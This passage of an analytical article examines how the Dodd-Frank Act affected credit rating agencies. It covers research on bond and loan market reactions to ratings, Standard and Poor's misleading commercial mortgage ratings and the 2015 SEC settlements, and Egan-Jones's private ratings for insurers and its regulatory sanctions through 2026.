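If ratings didn't get worse, investors' weaker reaction to downgrades needs another explanation. DeHaan thinks the agencies' failures with mortgage securities damaged trust in all their ratings, since they used the same letters and brand names for corporate and mortgage bonds. He tested this with bank loans. After the crisis, the interest rate on a company's loan was less closely related to its rating, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to the rating. These declines were smaller for Fitch, which had played a smaller part in the mortgage failures, than for Moody's and Standard and Poor's. Lenders began to use ratings more again in the later years of his sample.

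These patterns fit a loss of reputation better than a change in the agencies' standards. But in the same years, section 939A required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, which may have encouraged lenders to do the same.

Another possibility is that agencies came to rely more on information that investors already had. Under section 933, an agency may have to show that it investigated the facts behind a rating, and published accounts are easier to defend in court than an analyst's impression of the managers. *The Causes and Consequences of Split Credit Ratings*, by Ainsworth, Huang and Svec, describes several studies that fit this explanation. One found that, after the act, agencies were more likely to downgrade companies following an earnings announcement. Another, by Ahmed and co-authors in 2019, found that agencies gave more weight to companies' financial fundamentals and that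 their ratings predicted defaults better as a result.

Ratings could therefore have become more accurate but less informative to investors. If an agency waits for a company to publish its accounts and then correctly downgrades it, the price barely moves, because investors read the same accounts. An agency that downgrades on private information moves the price more, even if it is wrong more often. Price reactions measure how much a rating adds to what investors know, which is useful to them but different from accuracy.

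It is also unclear whether price reactions to rating changes weakened at all compared with normal times. *The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2018) used corporate bond trades from 2003 to 2014, treated the boom and the crisis as separate periods, and measured the change in price from five days before a rating change to five days after it.

| Bonds | Average price fall after a downgrade, before the crisis | After Dodd-Frank |
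|---|---|---|
| Companies outside finance | 0.70% | 1.10% |
| Banks and other financial companies | 0.45% | 0.24% |

Downgrades of ordinary companies moved bond prices most during the crisis, when bonds were hard to sell, and least during the boom, with reactions after the act falling in between. Dimitrov and colleagues combined the boom and the crisis into a single "before" period, and about 55% of its downgrades came from 2008 or later. Their average fall of 1.023% would result if bonds had fallen 0.70% after downgrades in 2006 and 2007 and about 1.29% after downgrades from 2008 until the act. This is only an illustration because the two studies use different samples, but it shows how the same market could produce both results.

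Jankowitsch and colleagues also criticize the 22-month window as too short for a law that came into force over several years. They found that downgrades of non-financial bonds were no longer late after the act, because bond prices no longer moved ahead of them. Investors anticipated upgrades more clearly than before, however, which suggests that agencies had become slow to upgrade, as one would expect if optimism carried the larger penalty. These results give some support to the asymmetry that worried Dimitrov and colleagues, but the effect appears in upgrades, where their own study found little change.

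The result for financial companies is less encouraging. Jankowitsch and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of banks, which makes it more expensive for agencies to learn anything new about them. Mortgage securities are also expensive to analyse, so if this explanation is right, the act may have done least for the kinds of debt where ratings most needed to improve.

### Disagreements between agencies

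Ainsworth and colleagues studied 1,468 bonds that American companies issued between 2006 and 2015. Moody's and Standard and Poor's gave different ratings to 52.0% of new bonds before the Dodd-Frank Act and 57.9% after it. The increase came from investment-grade bonds and bonds near the junk line. It was largest, at 15 to 20 percentage points, when the company hadn't recently announced its earnings or when its shares were hard to trade. The researchers found no similar increase among bonds from the other G7 countries, where the act did not apply, so a worldwide change in credit markets is an unlikely explanation.

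The study concludes that each agency began doing more of its own research where public information was scarce. That would be an improvement, because two ratings are more useful when the agencies don't make the same mistakes. In the mortgage boom, the large agencies agreed with each other and were wrong. But agencies would also disagree more if their judgements had become less reliable, and the study didn't test whether ratings on these bonds predicted defaults better.

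Investors seem to have worried less about disagreements between rating agencies after the act. Companies with split ratings had paid about 0.23 percentage points more interest than similar companies whose ratings matched, and afterwards they paid 0.12 points more. That 0.11-point drop saves a company $550,000 a year on a $500 million bond. Investors had been pricing these bonds by the lower rating, which regulators typically used, and after the act they priced them closer to the average of the two ratings.

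The same change in regulation made a third rating less valuable. A company with one rating just above the junk line and one just below it could ask a third agency, usually Fitch, for a rating that would decide whether its bonds counted as junk. Huang, Svec and Wu (2019), in *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings*, found that companies became less likely to buy a third rating after Dodd-Frank, and that a third rating near the junk line had much less effect on the company's borrowing costs.

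The decline in third ratings could be good news, since a rating that mainly serves to get around a rule gives investors little information. But Huang and colleagues also found that companies without a third rating manipulated their reported earnings more and had more volatile sales and cash flow. Because companies choose whether to pay for a third rating, riskier ones may have dropped it because they expected a bad result. Fewer third ratings also mean less business for Fitch, and so less of the competition that the 2006 act was meant to increase.

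### State government bonds

Ratings of American states appear to have moved in the opposite direction from company ratings. Johnson, Abbas and LaFontant examined Standard and Poor's ratings of 38 states from 2004 to 2014 in *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields*. They found higher ratings, fewer downgrades and more upgrades after the act, and concluded that it had disciplined the agency.

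Higher ratings could be more accurate for states because agencies had long rated them too harshly. States and cities defaulted much less often than companies with the same grade, and Moody's and Fitch admitted that their municipal ratings were low by comparison. Dodd-Frank required each agency to use its symbols consistently for all kinds of debt, which should have pushed these ratings up. Agencies could also be penalized for rating states too low. Connecticut sued over its ratings in 2008 and settled in 2011 for a $900,000 credit towards future ratings, far less than Standard and Poor's later paid over its optimistic ratings of mortgage securities.

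The study's evidence is much weaker than its reasoning. Johnson and colleagues say that a state was 2.7 times as likely to get a higher rating after the act. They seem to have calculated this by raising e to their coefficient of 0.994, which would give an odds ratio in a logit model. But they used a probit, in which a coefficient of this size would raise a 50% chance to about 84% and a 10% chance to about 39%, so no single multiple describes the effect.

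Nor do the ratings themselves show much of a jump:

| | 2004 | 2009 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States rated AAA | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| States rated AA+ | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| States rated AA | 14 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| States rated AA- or lower | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Nearly all the improvement came before 2010. The yearly figures in the study imply that Standard and Poor's downgraded about 1.8 of the 38 states a year from 2004 to 2009 and 2.0 a year from 2011 to 2014, while upgrades fell from about 3.2 a year to 1.8. The study finds higher ratings, fewer downgrades and more upgrades only after adjusting for unemployment and state budgets, both of which the recession had worsened. The simplest reading is that Standard and Poor's kept its ratings of states steady through a bad period, which may have been right but isn't evidence that Dodd-Frank changed its behaviour.

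The two studies therefore shared a weakness, because agencies that change ratings slowly would produce both results even if the law had no effect. Companies' finances improved quickly after 2010 but their ratings rose only a little, so the agencies looked too strict in a regression. States' finances were worse after 2010 than in the boom but their ratings barely moved, so the agency looked more generous.

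### Companies that borrowed less

Companies may have reacted to the act even if the agencies' standards didn't change. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Sharma, Adhikari and colleagues, 2022) compared low-rated companies with similar unrated ones. Both groups went through the same recovery, but only the rated companies could be downgraded. For example, if low-rated companies cut their borrowing by 10% and unrated ones by 4%, this method would attribute the six-point difference to the act.

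Sharma and colleagues found that low-rated companies significantly reduced both their borrowing and their investment compared with unrated companies. They argue that the low-rated companies kept their debt down because they feared another downgrade, which would have been expensive. They also report that neither the financial crisis nor a shortage of credit explains the difference.

The study builds on the finding that Dodd-Frank made downgrades more likely regardless of a company's credit quality, which deHaan's results call into question. But even if the agencies never became less accurate, managers might have expected harsher ratings and invested less as a result. Whether that was a loss depends on how accurate ratings were before 2010. If the agencies had been too generous to weak companies, accurate ratings would have discouraged some of the borrowing that disappeared.

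## Standard and Poor's and commercial mortgage securities, 2011–2015

The corporate bond studies leave out structured finance, but one case from that market dates from the first years after Dodd-Frank. Standard and Poor's changed how it rated commercial mortgage securities without telling investors. When investors noticed, it lost all its business in the main part of the market, then won some of it back with new criteria that it supported with a misleading study.

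### A change in the model

The case concerns conduit/fusion deals, which pool dozens of loans on offices, shops, hotels and flats, including a few large loans. They made up 85% of outstanding commercial mortgage securities in April 2009, according to *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017), an initial decision by an SEC administrative law judge.

To predict whether a loan would default before it fell due, analysts at Standard and Poor's divided the property's yearly cash flow by the yearly payments on the loan. If the ratio was below 1 and the borrower owed more than the property was worth, the model predicted a default. The more defaults it predicted, the fewer AAA bonds the bank could sell.

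The yearly payment is a percentage of the loan, called the loan constant. In 2009 Standard and Poor's published a table of deliberately high constants, to allow for bad conditions. During 2010 it used either the table's figure or the loan's real one, whichever was higher. In December 2010 the group that rated new deals, under Barbara Duka, began averaging the two. This had the following effect on a Morgan Stanley deal in February 2011, whose properties earned about $10.15 million for every $100 million of loans:

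| | Loan constant | Payments on $100m of loans | Cash flow divided by payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the report to investors | 8.46% | $8.46m | 1.20 |
| Figures behind the rating | 7.62% | $7.62m | 1.33 |

The bank received the second set of figures and investors received the first. An official in the agency's criteria group testified that averaging the constants, instead of always using the higher one, reduced the protection under AAA bonds by several percentage points.

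The analysts had a reasonable argument for the change. Most of these loans had fixed interest rates, so the payments couldn't rise, and a model that assumed higher payments would predict too many defaults. The judge, James Grimes, found no evidence that Duka had made the change to win business. He fined her $7,500 for negligently failing to make sure investors heard about it. Analysts blamed the wrong figures on copying from earlier reports. But the agency's chief credit officer, Mark Adelson, testified that Duka had told him she left out the average because she didn't want to explain why her group's method differed from the one for monitoring older deals.

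The SEC's order against Standard and Poor's, in which the agency admitted certain facts, makes the change look less innocent. According to the law blog SEC Actions, the group changed the assumption after its conduit/fusion business had declined. Duka didn't have to accept the order's findings, because the settlement bound only the agency.

### The withdrawal of July 2011

In July 2011, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were about to sell a $1.5 billion deal. Standard and Poor's gave a preliminary AAA rating to bonds with only 14.5% of the pool beneath them to absorb losses first. Its published criteria implied 19% for a typical pool, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015). Investors complained in writing, and one asked how the agency could rate 96.25% of the deal BBB or better.

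Senior managers investigated and found the averaging. On 28 July the agency withdrew its ratings from the Goldman deal and from a $1.2 billion deal involving the government-backed mortgage company Freddie Mac. Goldman and Citigroup couldn't complete their sale for weeks.

Despite the withdrawal, the analysts on the Goldman deal recorded their unanimous view that they had rated it correctly. In August Standard and Poor's announced that averaging was consistent with its definitions and that it would keep using the method. It left its ratings in place on the six deals it had already completed that way. Morningstar, a smaller agency, had calculated the same protection for the Goldman deal.

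Banks then stopped hiring Standard and Poor's for conduit/fusion deals for more than a year. They still hired it for other commercial mortgage securities. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported that the three deals Standard and Poor's had rated since June 2012 were all linked to single property owners.

Economic models of reputation predict this punishment, which came within weeks, long before any regulator acted. But banks hire the agencies, and the withdrawal had cost them money. They may have been punishing Standard and Poor's for a lenient rating that investors no longer trusted, or for withdrawing a rating just before a sale. If agencies concluded that the withdrawal was the reason, they would be more reluctant to correct a doubtful rating at the last moment.

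### New criteria and the Great Depression study

Standard and Poor's proposed new criteria in June 2012 and adopted them in September. It said they would protect the AAA bonds in a typical deal against losses of about 20%. To support that number, it published an article in late June in which it estimated that commercial mortgages lost about 20% under conditions like those of the Great Depression, its usual benchmark for AAA.

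A senior employee had done the research. According to the SEC, his early estimates of the loss exceeded 50%, and his completed analysis put it at about 29.5%. He noted that the 20% benchmark "may be understating the potential losses". After discussions with the group that would use the criteria, he changed how the analysis treated loans that took a long time to resolve, and the results then supported 20%. The published version excluded defaulted loans that took more than three years to resolve, including many with the worst losses. It also covered loans made from 1900 onwards, many of which the Depression never affected, and used discounted losses, which are smaller than the losses analysts normally report.

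On a $1 billion pool with 20% protection, a loss of 29.5% would cost the AAA investors $95 million, or about 12% of their money.

The researcher told a confidant that the article had become a "sales pitch" for the criteria, and he worried that he might have to answer to the Justice Department or the SEC. Yet in his self-evaluation he praised his work on it and wrote about balancing "the best theoretical solution and the best business solution".

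The agency also misdescribed the criteria themselves. It had tested them on eight deals with what it called typical levels of debt and cash flow. The AAA protection required for these deals ranged from 14.8% to 21.3% and averaged 18.8%. Six of the eight were less diversified than the typical deal, and the criteria would have required even less protection if those deals had been as diversified. A reader who compared the advertised 20% with the old 19% would have thought the criteria had become stricter, but for such deals they probably hadn't.

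Some investors suspected this at the time. Christopher Sullivan, chief investment officer of the United Nations Federal Credit Union, told reporters that the proposal suggested "somewhat more lenient treatment". In October 2012 JP Morgan became the first bank to hire Standard and Poor's again for a conduit/fusion deal. It also hired three other agencies, which some investors took as an attempt to calm doubts about Standard and Poor's. Standard and Poor's had rated about 25 such deals by June 2014.

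### The SEC's orders of January 2015

The SEC (2015) announced three settlements with Standard and Poor's on 21 January 2015. Andrew Ceresney, the SEC's head of enforcement, called them its first enforcement actions against a major ratings firm. The amounts for the first order come from NYU Law's *Standard & Poor's Ratings Services*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases.

| Conduct | Payment | Other terms |
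|---|---|---|
| Averaging loan constants in 2011 while publishing figures from the stricter method | $35 million penalty, $6.2 million of gains and $0.8 million of interest | Admitted some facts; no new conduit/fusion ratings for 12 months |
| The Great Depression article and the misdescribed criteria | $15 million penalty | Retracted the article and corrected the criteria; admitted nothing |
| Departing from published assumptions when monitoring residential mortgage securities, 2012–2014 | $1 million penalty | Had reported itself; promised better internal controls; admitted nothing |

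The agency paid another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts, which had brought parallel cases.

These penalties were larger, relative to the business, than those for the mortgage boom. If the $6.2 million was roughly what the agency earned from the six deals it completed in 2011, each deal paid about $1 million, and the 25 later deals would have brought in about $25 million. The agency paid about $76 million over commercial mortgage securities, including the state settlements, against total fees of about $31 million. On these rough figures, it would have expected to gain from breaking the rules only if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 40%. The actual threshold is lower because fees aren't all profit.

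The SEC's ban probably did little harm. GlobalCapital's *The SEC banned who from rating what?* predicted that issuers and investors would barely notice, because Standard and Poor's share of the market had fallen to about a tenth of its 2007 level. After the ban ended, the agency returned by rating a deal with $870.6 million of loans, according to Business Recorder's *After ban, S&P returns to CMBS ratings*.

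### How much more generous the later ratings were

Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, used the episode to test how an agency behaves after it loses its reputation. They conclude that Standard and Poor's eased its standards compared with other agencies and recovered part of its business. The figures here come from their 2016 working paper, *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market*.

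The study covers 3,678 ratings that Standard and Poor's, Moody's and Fitch gave to tranches of 153 conduit/fusion deals between 2008 and 2014. Standard and Poor's had rated 32 of the deals. Most tranches had ratings from two or more agencies, so the study could compare Standard and Poor's ratings with those of Moody's and Fitch on the same tranche, and therefore on the same loans.

Before July 2011, Standard and Poor's had never disagreed with the other two on any tranche. Afterwards its ratings were higher on average, by the following amounts:

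| Tranches compared | Average increase relative to Moody's and Fitch |
|---|---|
| All conduit/fusion tranches | 0.09 notches |
| Excluding tranches that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 notches |
| Deals from issuers with a large market share | 0.14 notches |
| Deals from issuers with a small market share | 0.03 notches (not significant) |
| Other commercial mortgage securities | No significant change |

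A notch is one step, such as from A to A+. An average of 0.09 notches is equivalent to the agency rating about one tranche in eleven a notch higher than its rivals did and matching them on the rest. Baghai and Becker acknowledge that the effect is small, but it was concentrated where the commercial motive was strongest. Ratings of other commercial mortgage securities showed no such change, which also counts against the idea that Standard and Poor's had simply become more optimistic about property.

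Baghai and Becker measured market share as the percentage of each quarter's deals that an agency rated. Standard and Poor's share fell by about 70 percentage points relative to Moody's and Fitch while banks were shunning it. After September 2012 it was still about 43 points down, so it had regained roughly 28 points, or two-fifths of the loss. Baghai and Becker can't prove that the higher ratings caused the recovery, since the agency may also have cut its fees.

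The comparison includes only deals for which a bank chose to hire Standard and Poor's. Banks shopping for ratings would have hired it mainly when it was more generous than its rivals, so some of the gap could have arisen even if its average opinion hadn't changed. Another possibility is that Moody's and Fitch were too strict. Later defaults could help show whose ratings were more accurate, but when Baghai and Becker checked, none of the deals sold from 2011 to 2014 had defaulted.

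Standard and Poor's published its performance statistics throughout these years, but they couldn't reveal a looser standard on bonds that hadn't defaulted. Investors noticed the 2011 change because they compared the protection in a new deal with what the agency had said it would require.

### Sharing data with agencies that nobody hired

The episode also shows how much power issuers have over rating agencies. Before hiring any agency, a bank would give several of them about two weeks to sample the loans and say how much protection for investors they would require, so strict agencies could lose work. Financial Advisor, a magazine for investment advisers, reported in 2014 that banks had begun dropping Moody's from commercial mortgage deals after it demanded more protection.

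The SEC had already tried to weaken this power through Rule 17g-5. Since June 2010 the rule has required banks to post a structured deal's data on a password-protected website, where registered agencies that the bank didn't hire can read it if they promise to use it only for ratings. The rule also forbids an agency to rate a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue.

Agencies appear to have published very few ratings this way. Rating a deal properly takes about two months of unpaid work and risks annoying a bank that might later hire the agency. An agency that opens the files of ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, so it can't freely search the files for bad deals. A short commentary takes less work, and agencies have published these more often. Standard and Poor's published one in 2010 on a commercial mortgage deal it didn't rate. In July 2011 the Goldman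 deal was open to rival agencies under the rule, but it was investors who raised the alarm.

### Letting a board choose the agency

In May 2010 the Senate passed Senator Al Franken's plan for a board that would choose the agency to give each structured security its first rating. Investors would have held a majority on the board. It could have used a lottery, a rotation or a formula that rewarded accuracy, but it could not have considered which agency the issuer preferred. Issuers would have remained free to buy more ratings.

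Section 939F replaced the plan with a study. It told the SEC to adopt the Senate's system afterwards unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better, but let the SEC judge whether any rule was necessary. In their 2012 report, the SEC's staff considered Franken's system, a stronger version of Rule 17g-5 and other ways of paying agencies, but recommended a round table instead. The SEC held it in May 2013 and proposed no rule. Mandel notes that the SEC hosted several more meetings on payment models in 2019 and 2020, but it hasn't adopted one.

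Opponents of assigned ratings argue that agencies would have less reason to invest in better analysis if a board sent them work regardless of its quality. This is true of a lottery, in which an agency that spent millions on a better model of commercial property would get no more deals than one that spent nothing. But a lottery would also remove the reward for generous ratings. The objection assumes that banks now reward good analysis, and the experience of Moody's suggests that they sometimes do the opposite.

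A lottery would also remove the market's penalty of lost business. Standard and Poor's would have kept receiving conduit/fusion deals after July 2011, so it would have had no business to win back, but it would have faced no penalty for misleading investors until the SEC acted three and a half years later.

A formula that sent more work to accurate agencies could restore the incentive to rate accurately, if the board could measure accuracy. In 2014, the board couldn't have used defaults to distinguish Standard and Poor's from its rivals. It could have used other evidence, such as whether each agency followed its published method, which would have counted against Standard and Poor's in 2011. Marking agencies down for disagreeing with the others would do harm, since in 2006 it would have penalized any agency that doubted mortgage CDOs.

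The other main objection is to government involvement in choosing forecasters. Investors might treat an assigned rating as officially approved, much as they came to rely on NRSRO status after 1975. Officials might also favour agencies whose opinions they liked. Standard and Poor's downgraded the United States in August 2011, a week after it withdrew the Goldman rating, and would have had reason to worry about a board that answered to the SEC. Franken's plan covered only structured finance, so the board wouldn't have chosen who rated government debt, but it could still have assigned an agency less structured finance work.

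The easiest way to answer either objection makes the other worse. A lottery leaves officials almost nothing to influence but gives agencies little reason to improve. A formula that rewards accuracy gives them a reason, but someone has to write the formula and judge the results. Weak incentives seem the smaller risk in a market where issuers already choose agencies partly by how little protection for investors they require. A trial limited to commercial mortgage securities could have tested this, since banks sold dozens of similar deals a year and several agencies could rate them.

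## Egan-Jones and ratings of privately placed debt, 2022–2026

Investors caught Standard and Poor's in 2011 because they could compare a preliminary rating with published criteria. They can't make that comparison with a private rating, which an agency shows only to its client and a few investors. Most private ratings cover private credit, which is loans that funds and insurers make directly to companies. Small agencies issue most of these ratings, and Egan-Jones is among the most prolific.

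### Why insurers want private ratings

The state insurance regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), sorts insurers' bonds and loans into six designations. The first two are investment grade, and an unrated loan falls into the sixth, which requires the most capital. Since 2004 a rating from a recognized agency has in most cases set the designation automatically, as it did for more than 152,000 securities in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026). The NAIC recognizes every agency registered with the SEC and treats their AAA ratings as equivalent.

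An insurer that lends to a private company can hold less capital against the loan by finding an agency that will rate it highly. It can instead pay analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office to assess the loan. When it uses a private rating, it generally has to send that office the agency's report, so regulators can see the reasoning even though other investors can't.

Insurers held about $350 billion of privately rated investments at the end of 2023, according to Financial Times articles that Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency, filed with the EU's securities regulator. The total was $512 billion by the end of 2025, according to *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, an article on the Swedish news site Realtid. Scope competes with some of the agencies that the Financial Times articles criticize, but the articles include those agencies' replies.

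### Private ratings in the published statistics

The SEC's standard default tables cover all outstanding ratings in a class, such as companies or insurers. Read literally, that includes private ratings, though it is unclear how consistently agencies count them. The classes group ratings by type of borrower and don't separate private from public ones, so an outsider can't calculate a default rate for the private ratings. If privately rated debt defaulted unusually often, the class average could hide it, just as a broad class could hide bad CDOs.

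The rating histories have a similar problem. They are supposed to identify each issuer and security, which clients of private ratings want to keep confidential. In an order of 23 March 2026, the SEC (2026) wrote that the lack of public information makes it hard for anyone except the recipients to notice problems with particular private ratings. So the SEC doesn't think the histories, whatever they contain, let outsiders check these ratings properly.

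Defaults are also harder to define in private credit. A struggling borrower may have only one lender, which can agree to add unpaid interest to the debt instead of demanding cash. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, reported in May 2026 that such arrangements were becoming more common. The rating agency has to decide whether each one counts as a default, and outsiders usually can't check its decision.

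### Sanctions against Egan-Jones, 2013–2022

Egan-Jones has rated companies since 1995 and registered with the SEC in 2007. It added asset-backed and government securities to its registration in 2008. According to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), the firm had falsely claimed in its application to have rated issuers of these securities since 1995. The SEC revoked its registration for both classes in January 2013 and let it reapply after 18 months. The SEC opened proceedings on a new application in July 2018 and dismissed them that November, and the firm remained unregistered for both classes.

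In June 2022 Egan-Jones and Egan settled a second SEC case without admitting or denying the findings. The main episode began in July 2019, when the firm was late with a private rating of a property deal. The client threatened to take its business elsewhere and demanded the rating by 5 p.m. on 31 July. Egan, who ran both the company and its ratings group, told a colleague he was worried about losing the client, then promised the client a rating that day.

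At about 4:30 p.m. a committee met to consider a proposed BBB+. A senior analyst abstained because she lacked information she considered essential. At about 5:17 Egan took over as chairman and another analyst replaced the abstaining analyst. Four minutes later the committee approved the rating.

The client wanted a higher rating. It sent no evidence, although Egan-Jones's policy was to ask for written support for any objection. Egan told the analyst on the deal to develop a new rating tool in response to the client's concerns. On 12 August the analyst recommended BBB+ again, but Egan and a third committee member, relying on the new tool, voted for A-. For an insurer, that one notch moves a security from the NAIC's second designation to its first.

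An SEC rule required by Dodd-Frank prohibits anyone who takes part in sales from helping to determine a rating. Egan-Jones had a similar policy, but its chief executive, Sean Egan, could ignore it. The firm paid a $1.7 million penalty and gave up about $147,000 in gains and interest. Egan paid $300,000, and the firm had to bar him from any part in ratings or rating methods, though he remained chief executive.

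The order also covers four ratings that Egan-Jones issued in the two classes where it had lost its registration, without prominently disclosing that it was no longer registered. In one case, Egan-Jones told the client it could issue a new registered rating if the client restructured the deal as a loan or a company's note, and the client changed the terms.

### The 10% client limit

The 2022 case also involved a rule that bars an agency from issuing or maintaining ratings requested by a client that supplies 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in a financial year. The SEC reasoned in 2007 that an agency would find it hard to stay impartial towards a client whose departure would cost it that much.

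One client supplied 13.9% of Egan-Jones' revenue in 2017. In its accounts the firm recorded a $538,000 liability for "excess revenue refundable", exactly the amount by which the client's share exceeded 10% of revenue. The SEC found that the firm had no reasonable basis for expecting to repay it. The firm issued at least 39 new ratings for the client in early 2018.

These figures imply that the firm's revenue was about $13.8 million and that the client paid about $1.9 million. At Moody's, $1.9 million would have been about 0.2% of structured finance revenue in 2006. A small agency therefore reaches the limit much sooner than a large one. The limit probably wouldn't have restricted Moody's during the mortgage boom. Structured finance supplied 43% of its revenue, and if a dozen banks had split that share equally, each would have supplied less than 4%, yet the banks had plenty of influence.

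In November 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for an unusually large number of ratings before the end of the year. The firm expected this to push the client over 10% and applied for an exemption. The SEC had granted several before:

| Agency | Reason for exceeding the limit | SEC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| LACE and Realpoint, 2008 | They had earned the money before registering and before the rule existed | Exempted |
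| Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), 2011, and Morningstar, 2012 | They were moving to issuer-pays, and a few banks arranged most commercial mortgage deals | Exempted, then extended twice |
| Egan-Jones, 2026 | One insurer asked for many extra ratings | Refused |

The SEC noted that Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007, had been sanctioned for breaking it and already had a varied business. It also saw a greater risk of undue influence in private ratings than in KBRA's and Morningstar's commercial mortgage ratings. Those ratings were published, and such deals often had ratings from several agencies, so others could have spotted a favour to a large client.

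Egan-Jones (2026) replied that the client would have provided less than 15% of its revenue in a single year and that the refusal stifled competition. It also argued that it has fewer conflicts than agencies that issuers pay, because most of its business comes from investors.

The competition argument has some force. Moody's and Standard and Poor's account for about 82% of all outstanding ratings, according to figures that Egan-Jones (2026) took from the SEC's staff report of January 2025. A small agency can't grow without large orders, and any large order may breach the limit.

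The argument about investors is weaker because this client was an insurer, and insurers can gain from generous ratings, as banks could before 2008. An insurer loses money if a loan defaults, but a generous rating can reduce its required capital years before any loss occurs.

### The refusal of August 2026

Egan-Jones applied in October 2025 to regain its registrations for asset-backed and government securities. An applicant needs written certifications for each class from at least two large institutional investors that have used its ratings for three years. In a second order of 23 March 2026, the SEC (2026) questioned whether the certifications were valid, when the firm had started rating these securities, and whether it had the resources "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". The SEC cited findings from its annual examinations of the firm.

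Egan-Jones said it had made "great strides" in compliance, and Egan defended the firm's resources in a letter described in Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). The SEC refused the application on 12 August. Corso (2026) reports in Law360 that it did so because the application contained inaccurate information about the firm's asset-backed ratings. The 2013 case had also concerned what the firm told the SEC about its experience with asset-backed securities.

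Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it had applied at clients' request and that it expected to address any concerns. It kept its NAIC recognition and its registrations to rate companies, financial institutions and insurers, so the refusal doesn't stop insurers from using its private ratings of corporate loans. In October it hired a former branch chief from the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings as senior director of ratings, according to *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings* (Jarvis, 2026).

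The findings in these cases concerned conflicts of interest, statements to the SEC and internal controls, which the SEC can judge without assessing the substance of a rating. None of them was that a private rating had proved too high. Much of the evidence is not public, because the SEC relied partly on non-public examination findings and kept the submissions in the 2026 registration case under seal. Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to publish a yearly summary of the essential findings of its examinations. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the latest staff report on the agencies, published in April 2026.

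Some investors acted before the SEC did. Blue Owl and BlackRock, two large investment managers, named Egan-Jones in some fund documents as the one agency whose ratings they wouldn't accept. The head of Apollo, another large manager, said its insurance company didn't use Egan-Jones. In January 2026, Bermuda's financial regulator removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognized agencies. Congress had hoped for this kind of market discipline, but default tables don't seem to have prompted it. Critics mostly pointed to the large number of ratings the firm issued with so few analysts.

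Egan-Jones issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or one per analyst every 1.4 working days. The firm says its analysts have more than 13 days on average to rate a new deal, excluding subscription ratings and the monitoring of existing ratings, which take less time. Those may not be 13 days of work, since an analyst handling ten deals at once could have 13 days for each and spend little more than one day on it.

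### Do private ratings run higher?

The most cited comparison, an NAIC study of 2023 data, found that designations based on private ratings averaged 2.74 notches higher than those of the NAIC's own analysts. The gap was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Three notches is the distance from BBB to BB, and in Standard and Poor's long-run record the chance of default within a year is roughly three times as high at BB as at BBB.

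The study also followed 109 securities that moved from an NAIC assessment to a private rating in 2023. About 80% received a higher rating and 4% a lower one. Eight rose by six notches or more, all with ratings from small agencies.

Fitch cited the study in a report that criticized its smaller rivals. KBRA called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of trying to win market share. In May 2025 the NAIC took the study off its website "to undergo further editorial work". The NAIC didn't announce that the figures were wrong, and Fitch stood by its report.

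KBRA's complaint was reasonable, because the securities in these comparisons aren't a random sample. An insurer has the most reason to pay for a private rating when it thinks the NAIC's analysts were too harsh. Suppose the analysts and the agency are both unbiased, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 1.5 notches. If insurers keep only the private ratings that are higher than the analysts' own, those ratings will be about 1.7 notches higher on average, even though the agency hasn't inflated them.

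A gap of 2.74 notches could arise this way only if each side's errors had a standard deviation of about 2.4 notches. With errors that large, a few jumps of six notches would also be unsurprising. So the NAIC's figures could come from honest agencies, but only if either the private ratings or the NAIC analysts' assessments were too unreliable to set an insurer's capital.

The evidence that small agencies are the most generous is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Small agencies issued three-quarters of the higher ratings in the group of 109, but also at least three-quarters of all private ratings that year. If each of the eight largest jumps had a 75% chance of coming from a small agency, all eight would come from small agencies about 10% of the time.

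Comparing private ratings with public ones avoids relying on the NAIC's analysts. Realtid reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found privately rated bonds to be, on average, about three notches riskier than bonds with equivalent public ratings. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) also describes research that found ratings systematically understate risk, though this may be the same study.

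Rating analysts told the Financial Times that loan sponsors had approached their agency with lists of companies rated BB by Egan-Jones or HR Ratings, a Mexican agency. Their agency typically rated such companies from CCC+ to B-, four or five notches lower. The analysts work for an unnamed competitor, which may have seen mainly the worst cases.

Egan-Jones responds that in 2024 its public ratings for 1,170 issuers were, on a weighted average, within 0.19 notches of another major agency's, and that the other agency's rating was equal or higher 60.7% of the time. Egan-Jones was therefore higher 39.3% of the time, and if the two agreed on 30% of issuers, it was higher more often than it was lower. More importantly, these figures cover only public ratings, and the criticism is about ratings that nobody can compare with a rival's.

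The firm also says that defaults on the private debt it rates have been far lower than its ratings implied. If so, it could answer its critics by publishing default rates by grade and year, without naming borrowers. But a few years of low defaults would prove little, since private credit hasn't been through a long recession at its present size.

The research firm Absolute Strategy Research estimates that, if the NAIC's analysts are right, American life insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion of capital to keep their current safety margins.

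### Tricolor and First Brands

The bankruptcies of Tricolor and First Brands in September 2025 drew attention to ratings. Tricolor lent to car buyers with poor credit and sold bonds backed by the loans, and First Brands made car parts. Both collapsed amid allegations of fraud. Egan-Jones said the "legacy" agencies had misjudged both companies.

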